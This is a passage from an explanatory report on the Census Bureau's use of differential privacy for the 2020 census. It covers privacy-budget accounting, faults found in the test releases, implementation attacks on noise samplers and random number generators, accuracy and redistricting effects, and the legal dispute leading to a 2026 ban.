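All these conversions start from ρ, which is only an upper bound on what the noisy statistics reveal. *The 2020 United States Decennial Census Is More Private Than You (Might) Think* (Su et al., 2024) instead uses the Bureau's actual noise to calculate how well an attacker could tell two neighbouring datasets apart. It relies on f-differential privacy, a version of the definition that treats the attacker as running a statistical test and gives the lowest possible rate of missed detections for every rate of false alarms.

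*A Statistical Viewpoint on Differential Privacy* (2024) reports that, for the national-level counts with δ at 1 in 100 billion, the new analysis lowers ε from 2.63 to 2.32. (The 2.63 matches the total ρ only by coincidence.) Only part of this improvement comes from the new analysis, and the rest reflects the formula used for the starting figure. The national level had a ρ of about 0.065 in the redistricting data, for which the standard formula gives an ε of 2.63 and the tighter one already gives 2.42.

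The 2024 method needed simplifying assumptions, including that all the noise had the same variance. It also took about 1,000 hours of processor time for each way of dividing the budget, and the DHC has 946 of them. In 2026, Su and colleagues dropped the assumptions and cut the time to half an hour each, which let them analyse the whole file. They found that the Bureau could have reduced the noise variance by 15% to 25% without weakening the guarantee.

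That corresponds to noise typically 8% to 13% smaller, a worthwhile improvement. The published errors would not have shrunk by the same proportion, because much of the error came from post-processing. Better accounting also doesn't turn a large ε into a small one. If the redistricting noise had come from a continuous bell curve with the same ρ, exact accounting would give an ε of about 16.7, and the worst-case factor would still be 19 million.

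### What a factor of 328 million allows

Suppose an attacker is weighing two possible versions of Alice's record and gives the first a one-in-a-million chance of being right. A factor of 328 million would turn those odds into 328 to 1 in favour, making the attacker 99.7% sure. With the tighter figure of 17.43, the attacker could still end up 97% sure. If nothing more could be said about the 2020 system, its guarantee would be useless. The National Academies wrote that the protection achieved at such high values "is harder to know". They had trouble interpreting the figure themselves and, after circulating an early version of their report, deleted a statement about what it implied for likelihood ratios.

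But the factor describes an extremely rare event. How much an output reveals depends on the random noise, so the privacy loss is random too. For Gaussian noise, the logarithm of the probability ratio follows a bell curve with mean ρ and variance 2ρ, even for the pair of records that are easiest to tell apart. At a ρ of 2.63, the standard deviation is about 2.3, and a typical ratio is around e^2.63, or 14. For the ratio to reach 37 million, its logarithm would have to be about 6.5 standard deviations above the mean, which happens about 5 times in 100 billion. The chance of exceeding 328 million is below 1 in 10 trillion.

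Abowd and colleagues admit that the Bureau quoted a single pair of ε and δ because the full distribution was harder to explain to policymakers. But ε makes changes in the budget look more dramatic than they are. Between April and June 2021, the announced worst-case factor grew about 1,650-fold, while ρ grew 2.4-fold.

The other part of the defence is that the loss is spread over many counts, most of which have little to do with any particular secret. Moving someone from one block to another within the same tract changes no count for the tract, county, state or nation, so an attacker who already knows the tract gets help only from the counts for blocks and block groups. Similarly, only counts that involve race can help reveal a person's race. The largest single share of the persons budget, almost a third, went to measuring how state populations divide between American Indian and Alaska Native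 areas and everywhere else. In a state with no such areas, this revealed nothing new because the state total was already exact.

The Bureau's handbook gives separate budgets for several of these secrets. Converting the budgets into an attacker's success rates makes them easier to interpret. If an attacker knows everyone else's record, has narrowed the target's record to two equally likely possibilities, and sees every noisy measurement, the attacker can guess correctly at most Φ(√(ρ/2)) of the time. This bound treats the noise as continuous, and Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve.

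| What the attacker wants to learn | ρ | ε | Highest success rate, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The block, knowing the block group | 0.11 | 3.06 | 59% |
| The block, knowing the tract | 0.93 | 9.62 | 75% |
| Race, knowing everything else | 1.01 | 10.08 | 76% |
| The block, knowing the state | 1.67 | 13.40 | 82% |
| Anything the redistricting data could reveal | 2.63 | 17.44 | 87% |

(The ρ for race is the sum of the shares that went to counts involving race. The block groups are custom ones that the algorithm uses internally.)

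These limits are more informative than the factor of 328 million. They show that the guarantee gives some protection, because an attacker who starts with a 50% chance of being right usually cannot become certain. But a rise to 76% or 87% is substantial, and many people would not call that strong protection. Later products also raised the limit. With the ρ of 4.96 that Su and colleagues report for the DHC, the highest success rate is 94%.

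Real attackers know much less than the imaginary one. Among the most exposed people, the Bureau's reconstruction attack did about as well against the 2020 system as guessing. That result cannot rule out better attacks, whereas the limits in the table hold for any attack on the noisy measurements. The U.S. Census Bureau's *New Papers, Code, and Findings for 2020 Census Data Products* describes ρ as a "worst-case" guarantee and treats the actual disclosure risk as a matter for continuing research, which seems right. Because the budget was so large, the proven limits allow much more success than the Bureau's attack achieved.

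### What the invariants take out

All these figures, including the success rates, leave out the effect of the invariants. The modified guarantee that Bailie and colleagues proved for the TopDown Algorithm compares only datasets that agree on every exact count. If two versions of the census are identical except that one has Alice in Ohio and the other has her in Texas, their state totals differ and anyone can tell them apart, so the guarantee doesn't cover that comparison. The guarantee must still hold whatever the totals are, because a method that worked only for a national count of exactly 330 million would be useless.

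This exclusion does little harm for state totals, but invariants for small areas can matter more. The Bureau published the exact number of occupied nursing homes in each block. Suppose an attacker knows that a particular home had at most one resident on census day. However much noise the Bureau added to the population figures, the attacker can learn whether that resident was there by checking whether the block's count includes the home.

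A smaller ε does not always mean better protection. In an extreme case, an agency could declare every count in its data invariant and publish them all exactly. The modified definition compares only datasets that agree on the invariants, and no two different sets of counts would agree, so the procedure would satisfy the definition with an ε of zero. Bailie and colleagues liken comparing budgets under different invariants to comparing sums of money in different currencies without the exchange rates. They add that the problem is actually worse, because nobody knows how much privacy each budget provides.

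The U.S. Census Bureau says it has so few invariants because they weaken the guarantee. But its handbook calls the budget "the absolute upper bound of privacy loss", which is too strong given the invariants and δ.

### Who should choose ε?

No formula could determine what ε the Bureau should use. A larger budget helps everyone who relies on accurate counts, including small communities that want fair districts and funding. It reduces privacy mainly for people whose answers would be hard to guess without the census. Abowd and colleagues say that weighing these interests is, or should be, a job for policymakers, and that the research literature offers very little guidance on how to do it.

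It made sense to give the decision to DSEP because its members were responsible for both the accuracy of the data and the legal duty of confidentiality, and they could see test results that depended on confidential records. As career officials, they were also less exposed to political pressure than appointees would have been. The National Academies credit the Bureau with holding workshops and raising the budget in response to users' feedback, but add that it remains to be seen whether the increases exposed people to an unacceptable risk.

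The process was biased toward accuracy, however. State demographers, tribal governments and researchers could test each release against their own needs and ask for more accuracy. Ordinary respondents had no comparable way to see how much privacy they would lose under a higher ε. Few people of any kind took part, and the Bureau received only 11 comments in the last public round on the DHC. Because DSEP set its accuracy targets first, it could justify the budget as the smallest one that met them, but this does not establish that the remaining risk was acceptable.

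## What errors were found in the census software, and who found them?

A privacy-loss budget limits privacy loss only if the software applies it as intended. The Census Bureau acknowledged three faults in the programs that produce its protected data, one in 2020 and two in 2022. All three affected the demonstration data, which were test releases based on the 2010 census. No such fault is known in the 2020 results, but one could have gone unnoticed, because privacy software can fail without producing anything that looks wrong.

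### Faults in the test releases

| Test release | Fault | Who found it | Effect on the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2020, person records | The software never placed people in blocks with only vacant housing | A state partner of the Bureau | An exact fact escaped the privacy accounting |
| March 2022, housing records | The software applied the budget shares for geographic levels in reverse order | Apparently the Bureau | The total held, but each level had the wrong share |
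| March 2022, housing tables | Figures for some areas were misaligned | Jan Vink of Cornell University | None |

The 2020 fault was in post-processing. The TopDown Algorithm tends to put a few imaginary residents into empty blocks, like the holiday homes in the earlier example. In the September file, it could not do this in blocks or block groups that had contained only vacant housing in 2010. On 1 October, a member of the Federal-State Cooperative for Population Estimates, a partnership between the Census Bureau and state agencies, reported an anomaly in the data. The Bureau's *Issue Discovered in the Privacy-Protected Microdata File* (2020) attributes the anomaly to an unauthorised invariant.

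Because the algorithm could not move people into the vacant blocks, counts for the populated blocks around them may have been slightly more accurate. The test therefore made the system look a little better than it was, while users were comparing releases to judge whether post-processing had improved.

The Bureau said that the file put nobody's confidentiality at risk, because the 2010 census had already published exact counts of occupied and vacant housing. That reasoning holds for the 2010 data, but the same fault would have been more serious in the 2020 results, where the Bureau added noise to occupancy. For example, if a block had one house and no group quarters, and the software never placed people in vacant blocks, a published population of one or more would prove that somebody lived in that house on census day. Differential privacy with any finite ε rules out such certainty, but the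 announced ε would not have changed to reflect the fault.

The Bureau removed the constraint, added more code review and released corrected files on 16 November. Its policy committee was still due to settle the list of invariants later that month, according to the Census Bureau's *Now Online* (2020).

The March 2022 release tested the DHC, the more detailed demographic and housing file. A configuration file set each geographic level's share of the housing budget, and an error in it reversed the order of the shares. The Census Bureau's July 2022 notice, *Updated 2010 Demonstration Data Metrics Reflect Correction of Inadvertent Coding Error*, reports that national and state figures were much less accurate than the Bureau had intended, tract figures were slightly less accurate, and county figures were slightly more accurate.

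Reordering the shares does not change their sum, so the total privacy loss was still as planned and the overall proof still applied. But the protection for particular secrets, such as which block a household is in, depends on the individual shares. The Bureau later published the intended and actual allocations side by side.

The Bureau first discussed this error at a workshop in June, after the comment period on the file had closed, so users had spent the spring assessing housing data produced with the wrong settings. The Bureau also promised that later releases would keep most of the accidental gains in accuracy above the block level, if confidentiality allowed. Keeping those gains while repairing the national and state figures would take either a larger budget or better processing, so the mistake may have helped push the budget up.

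The other 2022 fault arose when the Bureau converted the protected records into summary tables. Vink reported it, and the Bureau announced it on 8 April in *Technical Issues Discovered in Latest DHC Demonstration Data* (2022). Errors in the geographic files had misaligned the state housing data for urban areas, legislative districts, ZIP code areas and school districts, but the underlying records were sound. Six days later, the Bureau announced the corrected data in *Corrected DHC Housing Demonstration Data Now Online* (2022) and extended the comment period to 16 May.

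This conversion used only data that the Bureau had already protected, so a mistake in it could not reveal anything more about respondents. Such a mistake could still have misled a school district that relied on the tables, and a privacy proof does not rule out that kind of error.

### Review before production

The Bureau issued the test releases while the software was still in development. In its July 2022 notice, it explained that the algorithm goes through "a thorough and independent external code review" before final production but not during development, because programmers are changing the code and settings too quickly. It said it had reviewed the redistricting software this way and would do the same for the DHC. In the meantime, it relied partly on users to find errors. After Vink's report, the Bureau described outside checking as "crowd sourcing" that complemented its own limited review.

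Little is public about the independent review. The software company Galois states on its web page *Census* that it audited the Bureau's differential privacy framework from 2019 to 2025 and verified that the implementations worked correctly. Neither Galois nor the Bureau appears to have published an audit report, so outsiders cannot see which versions the auditors examined or what they found. They also cannot see whether the auditors checked configuration files as well as code, which matters because the reversed budget came from a configuration file.

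The public record contains no error in the final products like the three found in the tests. The Census Bureau's *2020 Decennial Census Notes and Errata* covers corrections to population and housing counts, such as homes recorded in the wrong place. These corrections changed the figures for 148 local governments, but the mistakes were in the count itself, not in the privacy software.

The Bureau did correct one of its privacy claims. In September 2023 it published detailed tables by race and tribe, the Detailed DHC-A, with a stated ρ of 19.776. A separate algorithm produced these tables, and the Bureau had to convert that algorithm's own privacy parameter to ρ. In October 2024 the Bureau announced that a new proof had halved the figure to 9.888. The published data did not change. The old figure was a valid but loose upper bound, so respondents had better protection than the Bureau had claimed.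 However, its policymakers had chosen the settings based on a privacy loss twice as large as the one they could later prove. With the better proof, they could have published more accurate tables at the same stated ρ.

A hidden fault in the final data would be hard to spot because the system produces strange results even when it works as designed. Soon after the redistricting release, Roll Call's *Redistricting to test new Census method for protecting user data* (2021) reported that 16 children appeared to live alone in a wooded part of Jefferson County, New York, one of thousands of such improbable results. The noise caused these results, not a software error. Users could compare the test releases with the published 2010 tables, but they had no earlier version of the 2020 results to compare with the final data.

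### How a correct proof can fail on a real computer

The textbook proof assumes that the computer can draw noise from an exact mathematical distribution, using perfectly random numbers, and that an attacker sees only the output. On real computers, all three assumptions can fail while the results still look normal.

Exact noise is hard to generate because computers usually store decimals in floating-point form, which has a limited number of digits. The numbers they can represent are close together near zero and further apart at larger values. *Are We There Yet?* (Jin, McMurtry and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a program subtracts a secret number, known to be 0, 2,000 or 20,000, from another stored number and gets 0.1234567890004. The secret must be 0. If it were 2,000, the other number would have to be 2000.1234567890004, which the computer cannot store. The nearest numbers it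 can store end in 0003 and 0006.

The same thing happens when a program adds noise to a count. The usual method applies a formula to a random fraction from a finite grid, so some noise values can never occur. A true count of 0 therefore rules out different published results than a true count of 1. An attacker who sees a result that is possible only with a count of 0 knows the true count for certain. That result has a positive probability in one dataset and zero probability in the other, so no value of ε can satisfy the definition.

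*On Significance of the Least Significant Bits For Differential Privacy* (Mironov, 2012) demonstrated this for Laplace noise, then the standard choice. All four publicly available general-purpose differential privacy systems were vulnerable, and an attacker could break the guarantee with a few queries. Jin and colleagues extended the attack to Gaussian noise. In one experiment, the attacker had to tell whether a protected count was 0 or 1. When the noise came from the Go programming language's standard sampler, the attacker could rule out one answer at least 76% of the time, and was then right in at least 99% of cases. The attack also worked on a widely used library for training AI models with differential privacy. Adding more noise there made the attack more successful, because larger numbers have wider gaps between them.

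The Census Bureau largely avoided this problem by using whole-number noise. *The Discrete Gaussian for Differential Privacy* (2020) proposes the distribution that the Bureau adopted in place of continuous noise, which a finite computer cannot represent. According to the Bureau's technical documentation, the production system used an exact sampler for this distribution.

Whole-number samplers can still leak information through their running time. Some simulate coin tosses until the first head and use the number of tosses to set the size of the noise, so larger noise takes longer to generate. Jin and colleagues showed that an attacker who can time the calculation can estimate the noise and subtract it from the published result. Their attack on a sum protected with discrete Laplace noise succeeded up to 99.65% of the time.

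This is a serious risk for a database that answers queries while an analyst waits, but much less so for the census. Garfinkel and Leclerc (2020) report in *Randomness Concerns When Deploying Differential Privacy* that the Bureau's system ran on rented machines with no other customers on the same hardware, that all the software on them was trusted, and that attackers would not have precise timings. They gave these reasons for dismissing timing attacks on the system's encryption, but the same reasons apply equally to the noise sampler. The protection depends on how the Bureau ran the software, so someone who ran the same code as a public query service would not have it.

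### Ninety terabytes of random numbers

Randomness gave the Bureau more trouble. The confidential census data fit into a few tens of gigabytes, but the system needs noise for every cell in every area, including the empty ones. Allowing 64 random bits per cell, Garfinkel and Leclerc estimated that it needed at least 90 terabytes of random data. (The factors they list actually multiply to about 150 terabytes.)

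The first prototype used the Mersenne Twister, the default random number generator in the programming language Python. Its numbers pass many statistical tests, but anyone who sees 624 consecutive outputs can predict the rest. Garfinkel and Leclerc sketch how this could have undone the protection if the Bureau had published its noisy measurements, as it was then considering:

1. The attacker finds a run of 313 cells that must truly be zero, such as combinations of characteristics that nobody in the area has. The published value of each cell is then pure noise.
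2. From 312 of these values, the attacker works back to the random numbers that produced them and recovers the generator's internal state.
3. The attacker predicts the noise in the remaining cell to confirm that the state is right.
4. The attacker calculates the noise in every other cell and subtracts it.

Recovering the random numbers from the noise takes some effort, so the attack was not immediately practical. But the Bureau could not sensibly base a guarantee on that difficulty, and it replaced the random number generator.

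The replacement took several attempts. The team first restarted the generator with fresh randomness from the operating system before every draw, which was too slow. It then wrongly assumed that Intel's version of Python used the random number generator built into Intel's processors. Another Intel library, which the Bureau used in its 2018 rehearsal, had several flaws. While examining alternatives, the team found that an open-source package did not check whether the processor had supplied a random number. The package's developer promptly fixed the error.

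The team then planned to take all its random numbers directly from the processors. External reviewers objected because nobody can audit a generator sealed inside a chip. They cited an older standard for random number generators as a warning against relying on a single source. Researchers had found 12 certified products whose documentation described a fixed key in the source code, so anyone who obtained the key could attack them. Some reviewers preferred the operating system's generator, but it would have taken about eight hours to supply enough data for a run on 20 machines. In the clearest public example of outside review changing the design, the Bureau settled on a software generator based on the encryption standard AES, with starting values that mixed randomness from the processor and the operating system.

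Even a good generator of this kind slightly weakens the guarantee. The textbook version holds no matter how much computing power an attacker has, but software that generates terabytes of noise from a short random seed protects people only if attackers cannot break the encryption. Garfinkel and Leclerc state this assumption explicitly. They also assume that the copy of Linux on the rented machines matched the source code they had read, which they found surprisingly hard to verify.

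### What publishing the code achieved

The Census Bureau began releasing source code well before the 2020 census. *Disclosure Avoidance and the 2018 Census Test* (2019) accompanied the release of the rehearsal software, 62,572 lines of Python, and several sets of output from 1940 census data. In *Issues Encountered Deploying Differential Privacy* (2018), Garfinkel, Abowd and Powazek had complained of a "profound lack" of tools for checking whether such software was correct, and of people with the right skills. They compared the state of the field to public-key cryptography in 1989.

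The Census Bureau released its production code only after the data. It published the redistricting results on 12 August 2021, and its *Production Settings Demonstration Data Released with Today’s Redistricting Data* (2021) said the software would follow by the end of September. For the Detailed DHC-A, the code came out 13 months after the data. An outsider who found a privacy fault in the code could help the Bureau avoid repeating it, but nobody could recall the published data.

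Publication still had benefits. It let Su and colleagues use the Bureau's exact noise settings to show that less noise would have given the same guarantee. MGGG, which had managed to run the system, used it to study the effects on redistricting and voting rights. Because the confidential records were unavailable, *Census TopDown* relied mainly on reconstructed 2010 data for Texas and introduced a simpler version of the algorithm, called ToyDown. This research tested whether the results were still useful, which is a different task from searching the program for privacy faults.

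The three known faults also show that public code makes some errors easier to find than others. Anyone could catch a reversed budget by comparing the configuration file with the announced allocation, without running anything. Finding an unauthorised invariant would require either spotting one constraint among tens of thousands of lines or running the system and noticing that certain blocks never gained residents. The conversion fault occurred after the protected records left the TopDown software, so reading that software would not have revealed it. The two outsiders who found faults found them through the demonstration data, which far more people could use than the code.

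Outsiders also cannot confirm that the released program produced the published census. They would need the confidential records and the random draws, and the noise values remain secret, according to the Census Bureau's *Background* page for the software. The public has to rely on the Bureau and its auditors for that confirmation.

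## How much accuracy did the protection cost, and for whom?

The TopDown Algorithm made counts only slightly less accurate for counties and larger towns, but its errors were large compared with the populations of blocks, tiny towns and small racial groups. In a city of 2,500 people, it usually changed the total by no more than six. It changed a block's total by about five on average, and half of all inhabited blocks have 23 people or fewer. Swapping had caused errors of roughly the same size in counts by race, but none in total population.

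### Errors in total population

Outsiders could measure the errors in total population exactly. Swapping had left each block's total unchanged, so the published 2010 totals matched the confidential file. When the Bureau ran the 2020 system on the 2010 census, anyone could subtract one set of totals from the other. Kenny, McCartan and colleagues did this for the whole country in *Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection Methods* (2023) and found an average absolute error of 4.9 people per block.

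The error that the protection adds to a population count hardly grows with population. The Census Bureau's *Understanding Disclosure Avoidance-Related Variability in the 2020 Census Redistricting Data* (2022) reports that the count for a city of 2,500 is between five people too low and six too high 90% of the time. For counties, the range is four people either way. An error of five people is 0.2% of that city's population but more than a fifth of a 23-person block's.

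Accuracy also depends on whether the algorithm measures an area directly, as it does with counties. It does not directly measure voting precincts, school districts or most legislative districts, so their populations are sums of smaller pieces that each have their own error. In *Use of differential privacy for correctional group quarters populations* (2024), Prison Policy Initiative and Common Cause complained to the Bureau that noise in the prison counts may have exceeded what confidentiality required.

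### Why forbidding negative counts creates bias

As the earlier four-block example showed, the bias comes from the ban on negative counts, not from the noise itself. A simpler hypothetical case shows how large the bias can be. One block has 1 Hispanic resident and its neighbour has 59, and the algorithm has already fixed their total at 60. The noise adds or subtracts 4 in each block with equal probability, which gives four equally likely results.

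| Noise | Noisy counts | Closest counts that sum to 60 | Closest counts that sum to 60, with no negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| +4, +4 | 5, 63 | 1, 59 | 1, 59 |
| +4, −4 | 5, 55 | 5, 55 | 5, 55 |
| −4, +4 | −3, 63 | −3, 63 | 0, 60 |
| −4, −4 | −3, 55 | 1, 59 | 1, 59 |
| Average | 1, 59 | 1, 59 | 1.75, 58.25 |

Making the counts add up causes no bias here, because the errors still cancel out on average. The ban on negative counts changes only the third result, but that moves an average of three-quarters of a person from the large block to the small one. With noise of 2 instead of 4, the bias would shrink to a quarter of a person. If the small block had ten Hispanic residents, no count would go negative and the bias would disappear. A bigger privacy-loss budget therefore reduces this bias but does not remove it where counts are close to zero.

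The national data show the same pattern. Kenny and colleagues found that the final system added an average of two or three people to blocks with small populations and removed people from blocks with large ones. Precincts that were between 30% and 70% non-white lost one to three people on average. In *The Impact of the U.S. Census Disclosure Avoidance System on Redistricting*, an earlier study of test data from April 2021, Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) had found larger losses in mixed precincts. They suggested that the Bureau's accuracy target was partly responsible, because it covered only the largest racial or ethnic group in each area.

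Much of the error would recur if the Bureau ran the system again. Across towns and other places, the errors in total population from two independent runs had a correlation of 0.57. If each place's error consists of a fixed part and a random part that changes between runs, the correlation equals the fixed part's share of the variance, so more than half of it was systematic. (Kenny and colleagues estimate about 40% by squaring the correlation for adults, 0.63, but under this simple model there is no need to square it.)

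Post-processing also removed much more error than it introduced. Block totals calculated from the noisy measurements alone were off by 39.1 people on average, eight times the average error of the final figures. The final figures are more accurate because the algorithm also uses information about larger areas and rules out impossible values. Although they are biased, they are more useful than the noisy measurements to a mapmaker who needs a count for one block.

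### The fight over the noisy measurements

For a researcher studying thousands of blocks, the noisy measurements can be more useful than the post-processed data. Averaging over 10,000 blocks reduces a typical random error of 39 people to less than half a person, but a bias of two people stays at two. The noisy measurements also have a known error distribution, so researchers can calculate valid margins of error. Post-processing leaves errors that depend on one another in ways that no simple formula describes.

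In 2021 a group of leading researchers asked the Bureau to publish the noisy measurements, as Snoke, Bowen and colleagues (2023) recount in *Incompatibilities Between Current Practices in Statistical Data Analysis and Differential Privacy*. The guarantee gave the Bureau no reason to refuse, because the Bureau had calculated its privacy-loss budget for these measurements and publishing them would not use any more of it. But the measurements contain more information than the finished tables, and the budget was loose enough that some caution was understandable.

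A researcher named Phillips filed a freedom-of-information request in July 2022 for two of these files, one from the 2010 test and one from the 2020 census. The Census Bureau missed its deadline, and Phillips sued in October. On 1 December the Bureau refused the request, saying that it had destroyed the 2010 file on 26 March 2022 and that the law exempted the 2020 file from release. In its letter, the Bureau counted about 700 such files of 950 gigabytes each, which would total about 665 terabytes.

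The Bureau changed its position within weeks. According to Phillips's lawyers, Selendy Gay (2023), it announced in January 2023 that it would recreate and publish the 2010 file. In late March it agreed to release the 2020 file as well, and the American Redistricting Project records that Phillips dropped the suit two weeks later. The new 2010 file came out on 3 April. The Bureau published the 2020 redistricting measurements in June and those for the more detailed DHC later in the year.

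Snoke and colleagues point out that most analysts lack the computing power or the knowledge of differential privacy to make the corrections with these files. They add that a return to swapping would have left analysts no better off.

### Errors in counts by race

The release let outsiders estimate errors in counts by race. Swapping had altered those counts in 2010, so the true figures remained confidential and outsiders could not calculate the errors by simple subtraction. Kenny and colleagues instead estimated them by treating each noisy measurement as an imprecise but unbiased estimate of the true count.

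Subtracting the noisy measurement from the published count, and averaging over many areas, gives the average bias, because the noise cancels out. To find the typical size of the errors, the researchers used the formula

mean squared error = average of [(Y − N)² − σ²]

where N is the noisy measurement, σ² is the known variance of its noise, and Y is the published count from a separate run. Suppose that σ² is 100 and the squared gaps between Y and N average 109. The noise accounts for 100 of that, leaving 9 for the published count, whose typical error is therefore 3.

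The formula works only if the errors in Y and N are independent, so it requires two runs of the system. The Bureau had deleted the original 2010 file and had to run the system again to replace it, which happened to provide the second run. The researchers compared the new measurements with the published output of the old run.

Researchers found that the TopDown Algorithm and swapping caused errors of similar size. In a typical block, the count for a racial group was off by about three people, which can exceed the size of the group. Errors were larger for Hispanic and multiracial populations. One reason is that a Hispanic total is the sum of separate noisy counts for Hispanic people of each race, while the non-Hispanic white total comes from a single noisy count.

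In the largest cities, the TopDown Algorithm had a smaller average bias than the older swapping method, which had tended to overcount white people and undercount Hispanic, Black and Asian people.

These are rough estimates. Of the 40 estimates of mean squared error for the TopDown Algorithm, four came out negative, so the researchers set them to zero, since a true mean squared error can't be negative. The method also gives only averages over many areas, so it can't be used to work out how wrong a particular town's figures are. The Bureau could calculate the errors directly from the confidential file. Kenny and colleagues asked it to publish more of them, including errors for swapping, because they knew of no published figures for that method.

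### Drawing equal districts

Small errors raise a legal question in redistricting because districts must have nearly equal populations. Courts generally accept a state legislative plan if the gap between its largest and smallest districts is under 10%, which is about the same as keeping every district within 5% of the average. Congressional districts get no such allowance, and most states balance them to within one person.

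Kenny and colleagues tested in 2021 what would happen if mapmakers treated the protected data as exact. Using the April 2021 test data, their software drew 10,000 plausible congressional plans for Pennsylvania with every district within 0.1% of the average population. When they recounted the plans with the published 2010 totals, 9,915 broke that limit. They concluded that the noise made it impossible to follow the principle of "One Person, One Vote" as courts then applied it.

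Under the final settings, the largest errors among existing congressional districts in the states studied fell from more than 2,100 people to 319. For the Louisiana senate, though, many simulated plans still broke the limit. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Impacts of Differentially Private Census Data on State Level Redistricting*, Cianfarani and Cohen (2024) repeated that test with 100,000 plans at each limit instead of 5,000, and tried drawing the plans to a slightly tighter limit.

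| Limit on each district's deviation | Plans over the limit, Kenny and colleagues | Plans over the limit, Cianfarani and Cohen | After drawing to a tighter limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 5% | 23.4% | 0% (drawn to 4.5%) |
| 1% | about 75% | 74.2% | 1.1% (drawn to 0.8%) |

The two studies used different simulation software, which may explain the gap in the first row. Both sets of rates look alarming partly because a plan fails if even one of its 39 districts crosses the threshold.

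Cianfarani and Cohen found that the protection typically changed a district's population by 0.08%, or about 93 people in a district of 116,000. They modelled the error as a bell curve and assumed that a district was equally likely to fall anywhere within the limit L. Then the chance that a given district crosses the limit is about 0.4 × 0.08% ÷ L. For a 5% limit, that is 0.64% per district, and the chance that at least one district crosses the limit in a 39-district plan is 22%. For a 1% limit, the chance for the whole plan is 72%. Both plan-level figures are close to the simulated rates. Under the same model, a district over the limit exceeds it by only about 60 people on average.

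The tighter limit works because most of a district's deviation comes from choices the mapmaker controls. Cianfarani and Cohen tested 93 state legislative maps. With a 5% limit, the median map had 41% of its plans over that limit. Drawing to 4% eliminated every observed violation in 90% of the maps. The margin would differ for smaller districts or for plans built from blocks instead of precincts, but the results show that "impossible" was too strong a word for state legislatures.

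A safety margin cannot preserve the practice of making congressional districts equal to within one person. But that equality was always partly an illusion, because the census misses some people and counts others twice. *Census TopDown* argues that the data were never accurate enough to justify the practice and that the law does not require it. Alabama's lawsuit raised the separate question of which file the law should treat as correct.

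### Voting rights cases

To challenge a map under the Voting Rights Act, a minority group first has to show that it could form a majority in another reasonable district. The studies disagree about the direction of the error here. Kenny and colleagues simulated plans for the school board in East Ramapo, New York. In the 2010 data, 6,774 of the plans had two majority-minority districts, but 56% of those appeared to have only one in the April 2021 test data.

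However, they had to predict each registered voter's race from the voter's name and block, and the protected data skewed those predictions towards white. Cianfarani and Cohen counted adults by race directly, using the final settings, and found that the protected data tended to show too many majority-Black districts. In 9% of simulated plans for the Georgia house, the published 2010 data showed a different number of these districts, almost always fewer. The share rose to 66% when the software searched for plans with as many majority-Black districts as possible, as lawyers in these cases often do. This is probably because such a search favours districts barely above 50%, including some that are above it only because of the noise. The 2010 race counts are not exact either, so the comparison mixes errors from both systems.

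A group must also show that voters are racially polarised, usually with a regression of precinct election results on racial composition. *Census TopDown* tested how noise affects this regression by running an early version of the algorithm on reconstructed Texas records. The noise seemed to badly weaken the evidence of polarisation, but the problem nearly disappeared when the researchers dropped tiny precincts or weighted precincts by votes cast. Analysts should do this even without noise, because tiny precincts distort the regression.

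This more reassuring study has its own weaknesses. Aloni Cohen, who worked on both papers, and Cianfarani acknowledge that the early algorithm was very different from the final one, that nobody knows how far the reconstructed records differ from the real ones, and that the study did not look at sharp legal thresholds. Their later work gives better evidence for much the same conclusion about equal populations, but counting districts close to 50% remains a real problem.

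### Missing tables and delays

Users also lost detail. The National Academies report that the DHC has 36 block-level tables, while its 2010 counterpart had 73. For detailed racial and ethnic groups, two new files with two tract-level tables each replaced the previous 61 tables, although the new files cover groups with as few as 22 people in an area, compared with a minimum of 100 in 2010. The Bureau also warned users not to calculate average household size from the redistricting file, because the algorithm protects people and housing separately.

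The DHC came out in May 2023, more than three years after census day, whereas its 2010 counterpart took less than a year and a half. The National Academies attribute the delay mainly to the Bureau's late decision to adopt an untested method with no backup plan. A missing or late table may hurt a local planner more than a noisy one, and studies of numerical error do not measure that harm.

### How the noise compares with other census errors

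The census has always missed some people, counted others twice and put some homes in the wrong place. The Bureau simulated these errors using its follow-up survey to the 2010 census, so the resulting figures depend on the Bureau's assumptions.

| Area | Error from the TopDown Algorithm | Other census errors |
|---|---|---|
| County (90% range) | −4 to +4 people | −248 to +230 people |
| Block (average size) | 4.9 people | 5.5 people from missed or wrongly counted residents, plus 1.5 from processing and location mistakes |

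For counties, the noise is trivial compared with the other errors, but for blocks it is about as large as those errors and adds to them. Kenny and colleagues calculate that it increased the variance of block totals by about 75%. The increase is larger than this average in the smallest blocks, because counting errors shrink as population falls and the noise does not. In blocks with fewer than ten people, missed and wrongly counted residents cause an average error of only 0.4, so the protection is easily the largest source of error.

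For racial groups across large areas, the undercount matters far more than the noise added for privacy. Cianfarani and Cohen cite estimates that the 2020 census undercounted Hispanic people by 4.99% and Black people by 3.30%, and overcounted white people by 0.66%. At that rate, the census would miss about 500 Hispanic residents in a county that has 10,000, whatever privacy setting it used.

Funding formulas also rely on other imperfect data. In *Policy Impacts of Statistical Uncertainty and Privacy*, Steed and colleagues (2022) studied federal grants to school districts with many poor children. The grants depend on Census Bureau poverty estimates, which have known margins of error. They simulated how much money districts would lose because of those errors, then added noise from a hypothetical privacy system with an ε of 0.1, far stricter than the setting for the 2020 census. Existing errors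 cost the underfunded districts $1.058 billion, and the added noise raised the loss to $1.109 billion.

Cui, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Technical Comment on "Policy impacts of statistical uncertainty and privacy"*, objected to the statistical method. One of their alternatives more than doubled the estimated loss from existing errors, to $2.385 billion, but the noise still added only $44 million. Under either method, privacy cost about $50 million, a small part of the total misallocation. The study did not test the TopDown Algorithm, so it cannot show how the 2020 noise affected any grant. Steed and colleagues also found that the existing errors particularly disadvantaged marginalised groups, and that changing the funding rules could reduce the unequal effects of both kinds of error.

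## What did the courts decide, and why was the method banned in 2026?

No court has decided whether the Census Bureau may lawfully add noise to census counts. Federal judges rejected one challenge to differential privacy in 2021 as premature and another in 2026 as filed too late. The Department of Commerce then banned the method in an order that took effect on 4 June 2026. The order covers every form of added noise, including the swapping that some critics of differential privacy had wanted to keep. Data users who disliked the 2020 system have also objected to the ban.

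### Too early, then too late

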